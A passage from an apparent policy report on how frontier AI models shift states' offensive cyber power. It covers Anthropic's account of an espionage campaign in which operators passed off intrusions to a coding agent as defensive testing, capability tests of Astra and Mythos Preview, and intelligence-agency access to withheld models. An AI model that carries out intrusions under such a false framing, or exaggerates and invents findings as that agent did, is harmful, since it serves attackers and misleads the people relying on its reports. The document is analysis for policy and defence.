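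Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett also cite a success for defenders. In December 2021, about two months before Russia's full-scale invasion, a US Cyber Command team worked with Ukrainian network operators to find and disable malware that could have disrupted railways across the country. Millions of Ukrainians later fled by train. The authors ask whether Russia had counted on trapping civilians in the cities, but leave the answer to historians. Goldman worked as a strategist at US Cyber Command, which had adopted the approach the article recommends, so the authors were not neutral judges of that approach's results.

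Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers look at different operations. Maschmeyer deliberately left out operations that only collect information, while the examples of Fischerkeller and his colleagues are mostly theft and spying. Lindsay wrote in 2014 that hacking suits espionage and piracy because it is so poor at coercion. The researchers still disagree about how much years of stolen secrets are worth. Lindsay regards espionage as one of many inputs to a policy or an industry, while Fischerkeller and his colleagues think it can move a country up or down the ranking of powers. The evidence doesn't settle this, because a country's rise has many causes.

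The sceptics' findings therefore apply best to sabotage and coercion. They apply much less to espionage, and hardly at all to the surveillance of citizens, who have no security staff and cannot retaliate.

### Which limits AI relaxes

All of this research assumes that people do the hacking. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which AI did all but a small part of it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later, attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002.

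According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the operators built a control system around Anthropic's commercial coding agent and falsely presented the work to the model as defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including studying the targets, breaking in and sorting the stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The campaign targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source software. The model's output exaggerated its findings and included some invented results, so the operators had to check it.

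Anthropic's estimate measures the amount of work rather than its value, but it gives a rough idea of how much labor a state might save. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions, provided that checking takes no longer per target. A low success rate matters less to an agency that would be happy to break into any five of thirty chemical companies than to one that needs access to a particular ministry.

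AI most clearly relaxes the limit set by skilled labour. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the number of attacks has been held down by the need for skilled operators at most stages of an attack. Slayton found that skilled labour made up most of the cost of Stuxnet for both attacker and defender, so cheaper labour would change her calculation for both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a leading competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software and finished in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams.

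Attempting an attack has also become cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026, in which a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. The best public model completed more than half of the attack, whereas eighteen months earlier the best had made almost no progress. Mythos Preview did even better in later AISI tests.

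AI could also relax the limit on speed. Withers argues that sufficiently capable AI could shorten the long preparation that makes sophisticated attacks hard to coordinate with an invasion. Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed and control holds only if all else is equal, which it would not be if AI let attackers study a target faster. A team that could learn in three weeks what took Sandworm 31 months could gain speed without giving up control. It would still have to choose between a quick operation and a more careful one, but it could do either better than before.

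Money may then matter more than staff. Withers expects the strongest AI capabilities to require a lot of computing power each time someone uses them. An attacker can spend heavily on one valuable target, while a defender would have to pay for the same quality of protection across a whole network. This would favour rich states over most of their targets. Whether attackers will gain overall is uncertain, though. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that even before AI, scholars leaned towards thinking that hacking favours the attacker but had reached no consensus.

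### Which limits remain

AI helps least when the information attackers need isn't on a computer. A model can analyze the software that runs a centrifuge hall, but it can't determine the operating pressure if only the engineers know it. States will still need human agents for such targets.

Access to ordinary networks is changing faster. Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI exploits existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and does not yet create access where security is sound. This describes GTG-1002 fairly but fits the newest models less well. The same paper reports that Mythos Preview found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and a company that installs every patch on time is still exposed to flaws that have no patch.

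Secrecy may become harder to keep as the number of targets grows. Suppose that each intrusion has a 2% chance of discovery, independent of the others. The chance that at least one victim notices is then about 45% for 30 targets and over 99% for 300. One discovery can expose the other intrusions if they use the same tools, because investigators then know what to look for. The National Cyber Security Centre also found that current models tend to be fairly easy to detect when hacking.

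GTG-1002 was also easier to detect because it relied on a hosted model that Anthropic could monitor. A state with its own model would only have to hide from its victims.

Judgement is harder to assess. Models can now choose many of the steps in an attack, but somebody still has to decide whether a target is worth the diplomatic risk and what to do with the results. These decisions become more dangerous when a model invents findings. A false report may lose a criminal a few hours, but it could lead a government to accuse the wrong country or wrongly believe it can switch off an air-defence system.

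The remaining difficulty, especially for sabotage, is predicting an attack's effects. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who considers it harder to know what a tool will find, and how to cope with that, than to find an exploitable flaw. Many people have altered a power grid or a bank's network over many years, and a test on a copy misses whatever the copy leaves out. AI can speed up the testing, but someone must first get an accurate picture of the target. Withers expects unreliable AI to be less of a handicap for attackers who don't mind collateral damage, so the least careful states may gain the most from early systems.

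### What a state needs

A state that wants lasting power from hacking needs six things, and finding flaws is only one of them.

1. **Unknown flaws in hardened systems.** Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit, said that persistence will get an intruder into any large network without a zero-day. Makers of industrial control software also took an average of 150 days to issue repairs, according to Smeets, so even known flaws stay useful for a long time. Zero-days matter most against well-maintained targets, where older methods are slow or likely to be noticed.

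2. **Lasting undetected access.** Spying on a negotiation takes weeks or months, and a wartime foothold may have to survive years of software updates and equipment changes. A model that breaks in quickly but attracts attention is of little use for either.

3. **Scale.** A state can reach many targets, or choose one that holds information about many people. China did the latter when it took personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce.

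4. **Use of what is stolen.** Intelligence has to reach someone who can act on it, in time and in a language they understand. Models can translate and sort documents in bulk, which may help surveillance most, because recorded conversations are worthless until someone has gone through them. Stolen technology also needs factories and engineers.

5. **A supporting organisation.** GCHQ keeps a database of computers used by engineers and system administrators around the world, since these people have access to so much else. When US Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's use of the internet in 2016, legal experts helped to write the mission checklist and the plan for notifying others. A state can't download such arrangements with a model.

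6. **An advantage over rivals.** If both sides have the same model, the defender can use it to find and repair the flaws that the attacker was counting on. An advantage can also disappear through a leak, as the NSA found when others reused its tools in 2017. But it need not be large, because Maschmeyer expects even marginal gains to matter between closely matched powers such as the United States and China.

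## Do cyber thresholds already detect capability that gives states power?

Cyber thresholds partly detect capability that gives states power. The highest company thresholds cover the ability to break into well-protected systems through unknown flaws, which intelligence agencies value more than most criminals do. The thresholds contain much less about staying hidden, using stolen information or keeping an advantage over rivals, and a model's rating does not depend on who holds the model.

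The clearest test case is Astra, the model that led OpenAI to tighten its controls in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains why the company concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with restrictions on its strongest cyber functions.

### What Astra could do

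ExploitBench is a public test of whether models can build working exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the official fix, and it earns partial credit for partial progress. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have remembered some of these flaws from its training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled.

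OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced much less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Both test sets start from known flaws, so the scores mainly measure exploit-building. The two zero-days are better evidence for the Critical level, which concerns unknown flaws.

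OpenAI's security experts also tested discovery directly by giving Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines whatever a web page runs. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and gain full control of it from an ordinary user account.

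Astra had the source code in both tests, but agencies often want to break into software whose source code is secret. Not having the source code may matter less than it used to. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a program functions from the compiled file alone, using 262 files made from 19 private programs. With four attempts at each, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, as recently as March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had found that the best public models did much worse at this kind of work than at other parts of an attack.

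Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, was more cautious about Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the model to find. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. The company had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty:

| Difficulty | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
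| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and a modern phone, among other targets. It also took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the sandbox, so the attack would not have worked on its own against an ordinary user. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra can break into hardened systems. Test conditions may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI let Astra spend 41 hours on one browser with dozens of helpers. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises company thresholds for relying on words that leave a lot to interpretation, such as "significant" and "reasonably". The Critical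 definition has the same weakness, since it requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened systems without setting a number. The two successes that OpenAI describes in detail involve one browser and one operating system.

An intelligence agency might not need many exploits. A reliable way into one popular browser could give it access to ministries, companies and journalists in almost every country. The Critical level may therefore require more exploits than necessary to detect capability that matters to a state, and a model could be very useful to an agency before reaching that level.

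### Mythos Preview and the simulated networks

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was strong in the same areas, but its results depended more on the target. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card, describes a test with Mozilla's Firefox browser. Anthropic gave the model 50 kinds of crash in the browser's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview succeeded at least partly in 84% of attempts, compared with 15.2% for Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview took full control in 72.4% of attempts.

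Almost all the successful attempts used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85.2% of attempts, but it took full control in only 4.4%. The model could therefore exploit those two flaws reliably, but it struggled without them. Outside testers also found that it could not produce new exploits against a properly configured, fully updated sandbox. Five months later, Astra escaped a browser sandbox. The targets were different, so the two results don't measure progress exactly, but they suggest that this limit did not last long.

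AISI tested more of the attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also finished the 32-step attack on the company network in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

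AISI's second network simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment a military unit would need to reach to shut down a power plant. Mythos Preview at first got stuck on the network's office computers and did not reach the industrial part. AISI reported in May that the newer version of the model completed the whole network in three of ten attempts.

The improvement from three to six successes in ten attempts on the company network could be partly luck, because the samples are small. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. For GPT-5.5, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two successes in ten, while AISI's later report gives three. The overall improvement is much better supported, because it appears across many models and several kinds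 of test.

The National Cyber Security Centre's tests from March suggest the same thing, although Woodward and Rogoyski note that public models also did badly at managing several processes at once.

Computing power also affects the results. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the AISI research behind the two networks, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. AISI limits each attempt to a fixed computing budget, and it expects that Mythos Preview would do better with more. A rich state could afford to go well beyond that budget on an important target, so a test result gives a minimum for what such a state could achieve.

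In its cyber tests, AISI also disables the classifiers that normally block suspicious requests, to measure the most a model can do. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public could get from the same model, and better evidence of what a government could get if it had the weights or a contract for access without those classifiers.

### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

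At a Senate committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a more limited account. An unnamed US official confirmed that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had used the model to test highly sensitive government systems. The official said Mythos found some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

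The two accounts differ on a crucial point, because the official confirmed only the vulnerabilities, and an intruder also needs access to them and a payload. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so a foreign agency with the same model would still need a way in. The testers were working with the systems' owners and may have started with access that no outsider would have. Neither account gives the number of systems, the seriousness of the flaws or the test conditions.

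The difference between the two accounts would also matter under the cyber threshold that Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, published in a 2024 policy. This unusual threshold, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, lists access to a major government's previously inaccessible classified information among its signs of danger. If Warner's account is right, Mythos came close to meeting that description, but nobody has shown that it did if the official's account is complete.

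Even the official's version is significant, because finding flaws in such systems within hours would save any agency time, whether it wanted to repair its own networks or study a rival's. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, a British official similarly said that the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

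### Comparing the thresholds with what a state needs

The table compares the six things a state needs to gain lasting power from hacking with the thresholds companies publish and the tests companies and others run.

| What a state needs | Do company thresholds cover it? | Do tests measure it? | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in hardened systems | Yes, most directly in OpenAI's Critical level | Yes | Astra broke through a browser and an operating system; Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets |
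| Lasting undetected access | Barely; Anthropic's former threshold mentioned intrusions that are hard to detect | Short evasion tasks only | Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts and Sol in 51% |
| Scale | Yes, in OpenAI's High level and Magic's test of cost | Partly, through the cost and speed of single attacks | A simulated attack cost about £65; each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol |
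| Use of what is stolen | No, although one Meta scenario includes the theft itself | No | Real cases only, such as the Chinese campaign in which a model sorted stolen data |
| A supporting organisation | No, although Microsoft and Magic mention expert users | No | None |
| An advantage over rivals | No | Only by comparing models | Frequent changes in which model leads |

The thresholds and tests fit the first need best, but they also cover much of the third. Magic's threshold, for instance, includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework was just as specific. According to Jackson and colleagues, it suggested a high rating for a model that more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure. Such a measure would help assess what an intelligence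 agency gains, since much of its gain comes from savings.

Testers have focused less on whether models can avoid detection. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, examined more than 12,000 cases in which real attackers had tried to use AI. It found that evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (the ability to stay inside a system). The paper's own test of 50 challenges is now badly out of date, since the model it used solved only 11, but its criticism still applies to many newer tests. On AISI's undefended networks, for example, there was no penalty when a model set off an alarm. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

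The few results on evading detection are mixed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of simulated networks, showed that leading models could alter their code to get past some of the defences on individual machines. On Irregular's evasion tasks, Astra was only about as good as Sol, although it was far better at finding and exploiting flaws. Judged only by the Critical threshold, the improvement would have looked large, but it might have mattered much less to an agency that needed to stay inside a ministry's network for years. None of these tests lasts long enough to show whether a model could stay hidden for months.

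No cyber threshold covers what happens to information after it is stolen. Rodriguez and colleagues studied attackers who used AI to pick out sensitive documents from large collections, among other things. Better translation also helps a surveillance agency work through its recordings, but a developer would normally treat it as an ordinary product improvement. A model could therefore make a government's surveillance of its citizens much more effective without any change in the model's cyber rating.

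Thresholds can reasonably leave out the supporting organisation, because a developer can't measure an agency's lawyers and linguists by testing a model. Testing one model alone also can't show an advantage over rivals, but developers could at least compare their model with those available to others. Google compares its models with other companies' public models, which can lower its estimate of the risk from a release, but a large lead doesn't trigger a separate assessment.

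Even specialists can find such leads hard to judge. In June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and industry leaders asked the US government to lift a restriction on Anthropic's models. According to Finley, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories had an interest in keeping a tool that many of them might use, but many also used the alternatives every day. If they were right, a government with sole access to Mythos would have had a smaller advantage than Warner's remark suggested.

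### One model, three holders

Suppose a model can find ten unknown flaws in a popular browser and build a working exploit for each without human help, and can do the same with many other hardened systems. Under OpenAI's framework, the model is Critical whether a criminal group, a single signals-intelligence agency or everyone has access to it.

The criminal group wants money, and most victims will pay little or nothing, so it uses the exploits on as many people as possible. With so many victims, somebody soon notices. The browser's maker patches the flaw, and the group has to use another of its ten exploits. Banks, hospitals and their customers lose money, and the damage could be enormous, but the balance of power between states hardly changes unless the group works for one of them or attacks infrastructure in a crisis.

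The intelligence agency uses one exploit to spy on a dozen diplomats in a rival's foreign ministry and keeps the other nine in reserve. Nobody loses money and every computer keeps working. For the next two years, the agency's government knows what the rival will accept in each negotiation. The rival has no comparable model that it could use to find the flaw or to spy in return. This would be the smallest of the three cases by deaths and financial losses, the measures most company frameworks use, but it could matter most for the balance of power between the two states.

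If everyone has the model, the browser's maker has it too and can look for the same flaws. The agency's advantage then depends on how many the maker finds. Suppose the maker finds each of the agency's ten flaws with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The maker misses only two on average, but the agency needs only one, and the chance that the maker misses at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the maker's chance of finding each flaw rises to 99%, the chance that it misses any falls to about 10%.

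Wide access therefore greatly weakens the agency only if different users of the model find nearly the same flaws. Anthropic's Firefox test gives some reason to expect this, since almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. But those attempts all started from the same list of crashes, and an agency could use its own experts, more computing power or information about the target to find flaws that the maker had missed. Repairs also protect only the people who install them. Universal access would probably cause much more crime in the first months, even as it narrowed the gap between the agency and its rivals.

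The same model can therefore shift power between states most when the public sees the least harm. A model's practical capability also depends on who holds it. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for a sample exploit with its normal safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. OpenAI's Critical rating applies to both versions.

### Does a threshold need to consider the holder?

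There is a good case that cyber thresholds already detect capability that gives states power. Most criminals can make money from old flaws and stolen passwords, so they have little need for zero-days in hardened systems. Intelligence agencies and military units do need them, at least for their best-defended targets. OpenAI's Critical level, though written to prevent misuse, describes something close to what an agency would pay for. A developer that finds such a capability has learned something important about state power, whether or not its policy mentions states.

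A rating that depended on who held the model would also be hard to test. Engineers can measure whether a model escapes a browser's sandbox, but they have no reliable way to measure whether Britain would gain more from the model than France would. On this view, a threshold should measure capability alone, and the developer should consider the holder later, when it decides who gets access. OpenAI partly considers the holder at that stage by assessing both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, and by encrypting stored copies of Astra, which makes the model harder for a foreign agency to steal.

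The argument works only if somebody examines the holder later, but OpenAI's safeguards for Astra concentrate on malicious users and on a model that acts without permission. OpenAI plans its safeguards around three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on a common system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. A hostile state could cause any of them, but none involves quiet espionage against a government or the surveillance of citizens.

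Permission also matters in OpenAI's assessment. One harmful action it lists is an attack by the model on a live outside target without explicit authorisation from a trusted user. OpenAI says its trusted-access programme is for authorised defensive work, so an agency that secretly used Astra for spying under that programme would break the rules. If a separate contract permitted the spying, the Critical rating would not by itself be a reason to object.

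Thresholds can also miss changes in capability below and above them. A model far below the Critical level was enough for the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical, so a successor to Astra that solved 90% of Irregular's hard challenges would receive the same rating as Astra, which solved 39%. Jackson and colleagues object to fixed cut-offs because they classify risk as present or absent instead of estimating how likely it is. The balance between states depends most on the size of the gap in their capabilities. Two governments could each have a Critical model while one could break into twice as many of the other's systems as the other could in return.

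## Who can use a model that is withheld from the public?

The developer's staff can use a withheld model, and so can any organisation the developer approves. In 2026 the approved organisations were mostly software makers, security companies and operators of critical infrastructure, but they also included parts of the American and British governments. According to several news reports, the NSA was one of them and explored using Anthropic's Mythos to break into foreign networks.

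The table covers the Mythos models and two from OpenAI: Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security testing.

| Model and date | Holders | Countries | Permitted use | Who chose the holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Roughly 50 organisations, including 11 that Anthropic named: technology and security companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation | United States, for the 11 named | Finding and repairing flaws in important software | Anthropic |
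| Mythos Preview, June 2026 | About 150 more, in power, water, healthcare, communications, hardware and other fields | More than 15 | The same | Anthropic, after weeks of work with its partners and the US government |
| Mythos 5 and 5.2, from June 2026 | A small group of partners at first, later also security teams and life scientists who apply | Not stated | Cyber defence; life-science research | Anthropic |
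| Astra's strongest cyber functions, September 2026 | A small group of "alpha testers", including the US government; members of Daybreak Blue to follow | Only the US government identified | Authorised defensive work | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | A limited number of Daybreak Red customers | Not stated | Authorised attack exercises | OpenAI |
| All of these, from before release | The developer's own staff | Not stated | Training, testing and other internal work | The developer |

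### Anthropic's partners

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April along with Project Glasswing, a programme through which selected organisations use the model to secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All are headquartered in the United States.

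Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 partners, so the launch announcement had named fewer than a quarter of them. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in industries that the first group had hardly covered. It looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Fortune (2026) put the new total at about 200, which matches Anthropic's figures, though some news reports gave it as 150.

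Anthropic planned the expansion with the US government, the security industry, open-source maintainers and its existing partners. It has not explained how much government officials influenced the choice of partners.

Mythos 5 followed in June. Fortune describes it as a version of Fable 5, Anthropic's model for general release, without some of the safeguards. Anthropic passes certain questions about hacking or biology from Fable 5 users to another model, Opus 4.8. The public and the partners therefore use much the same model, and Anthropic mainly withholds its answers to those questions.

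Access has since widened. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. This lets customers benefit from the model without giving them access to it for other purposes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to the latest version.

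The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos in April through an outside contractor. The entry mentions no resulting harm, but the incident shows that a list of approved partners can understate the number of people with access, since each partner has its own employees and suppliers.

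### OpenAI's tiers

When OpenAI released Astra, it gave a small group of alpha testers access to the model's strongest cyber functions first (Fortune, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the testers were responsible for protecting critical infrastructure and included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so the US agencies that took part are not publicly known.

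In August, OpenAI divided its trusted-access programme, Daybreak, into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue covers a broad range of defensive work, such as finding and patching flaws. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and red teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation as a real intruder would. Many defenders had complained that frontier models kept refusing their legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

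OpenAI decides who joins after considering an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It limits members to authorised defensive work on systems that they own or have permission to test.

Companies can also build the models into services for their own customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 such partners, including Accenture, IBM, France's Capgemini and Britain's NCC Group. The partner controls the model, and the customer receives only the findings or repairs. Three of the 16, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are also Glasswing launch partners, so these American companies are among the first to get restricted models from both developers.

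GPT-6 Cyber appeared on 5 November and went to an even smaller group. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a limited number of Daybreak Red customers received it first. According to OpenAI, the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Most Daybreak members therefore could not use the best hacking model OpenAI had announced at launch.

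Users accept more supervision in return for access. OpenAI requires stronger proof of identity for GPT-6 Cyber and checks high-risk requests more often. It also told Johnson it would use data from Daybreak sessions to prevent abuse, though customers could still keep their work out of model training.

These restrictions also affect defenders. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI admitted the limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by government agencies and businesses.

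### The developers' own staff

Developers' employees have each model before anyone else, though they don't appear on any partner list. Some of them use it with fewer safeguards than any customer because they need to measure what it can do. They are usually also working on its successor. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before it released Astra to the public.

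OpenAI's protections against malicious people mostly concern outside users. The main obstacles for an employee who wanted to misuse the model would be the company's ordinary security and the chance that a colleague would notice.

A company has less use for offensive cyber capability than a state does. It has no armed forces and no legal authority to spy, so it would commit a crime if it used its model to break into a foreign ministry. Its employees matter more to state power than its own use of the model does, because they know how to get the most out of the model and a government can ask for their help.

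### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA reportedly asked for such help, although almost everything known about its use of Mythos comes from unnamed sources. In February the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, moved to cut off Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use. By 16 April the White House was nevertheless discussing federal use of Mythos with the company, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

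Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* cited two sources who said the NSA was already using Mythos Preview. One of them said the agency was among the organizations with access that Anthropic had not named. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model, but noted that other organizations with access mostly used it to look for flaws in their own systems. Reuters could not immediately verify the account, according to its story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

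In May the New York Times reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had personally approved Anthropic's continued supply of Claude to the NSA. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* explains that the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run the latest models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could run on older chips in the NSA's classified networks. Anthropic and the government were finalising a contract that barred the model from processing Americans' data. If the NSA runs Mythos on its classified machines, Anthropic presumably can't monitor the agency's use as it does that of ordinary customers, and would have to trust it to respect that clause.

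The Financial Times reported in early June that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. About six Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency to help staff use and customise the model, but the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting any active operation. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, says the agency began with its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and by June had started to explore offensive uses. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

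Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access after the Trump administration restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, which led the company to withdraw them. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose Mythos 5, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The NSA may therefore have had access through a defensive programme for the teams that tested American networks and through another arrangement for other staff.

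The administration lifted the restriction about two weeks after imposing it. The fullest later account is a New York Times story from August, which also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the US military's defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of adversaries, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials also described tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks.

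| Question | Likely answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the NSA have Mythos? | Almost certainly | Senator Warner's public account of what the agency's director told him; unnamed sources in several outlets |
| Did it use Mythos to test American systems? | Almost certainly | Warner's account; an unnamed US official who told The Economist's defence editor that the work tested the security of internal networks |
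| Did Anthropic engineers work inside the agency? | Probably, about six of them | People familiar with the arrangement, in the Financial Times |
| Did the agency look for weaknesses in foreign networks? | Probably | Unnamed officials, in the New York Times |
| Did Mythos help in a live operation? | Unknown | The Financial Times' sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting active operations |

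Warner is the only one of these sources who is named, and the official who spoke to The Economist said Warner had misunderstood the director about how much Mythos had achieved. The official accepted that the tests had taken place.

The evidence for offensive use is weaker. The newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people, and officials who wanted to keep the model had a reason to stress its value. One such official, who had recently left government, told the New York Times that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". But the accounts from June and August agree that the agency's interest went beyond defence, which is consistent with the agency's ordinary work.

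Whether Mythos has been used in a live operation depends partly on what counts as one. The officials quoted in August did not explain what they meant by looking for weaknesses in an Iranian network. They could have meant probing its computers over the internet, which Iran would regard as the start of an intrusion, or studying copies of the same software on the NSA's own machines without touching the network. No public account describes Mythos being used to help enter a foreign system.

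The engineers could matter as much as the model. An agency with its own hackers, linguists and lawyers still has to learn what a new model does well and how to connect it to existing tools. Six engineers who already know this can save the agency months of trial and error. No criminal group could get such help openly.

### British access

Axios also reported in its April story that the NSA's counterparts in Britain had said they could use Mythos through the AI Security Institute. The closest counterpart is GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre defends British networks while other parts of the agency collect foreign intelligence. Axios did not specify which part it meant or what the staff there were allowed to do with the model.

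The AI Security Institute itself certainly has access to Mythos, because it has published results from its tests of the model, which it runs with the usual filters switched off. If other agencies can use a model through the institute, safety testing also gives them access to capability that the public lacks. The United States may have a similar route. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the US cyber-defence agency CISA, reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing Mythos in April. Neither report suggests that the testers helped with spying.

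### From protection to concentration

A developer can end up supplying an intelligence agency without intending to increase a state's power. The developer may withhold a model from the public because criminals could misuse it. It then gives early access to the software makers with the most users, many of them large American firms, so that they can repair their products before similar models appear elsewhere. The government also has systems to repair, which is a reason to give it access too. In the United States, the agency that looks for flaws in military networks, the NSA, also breaks into foreign ones.

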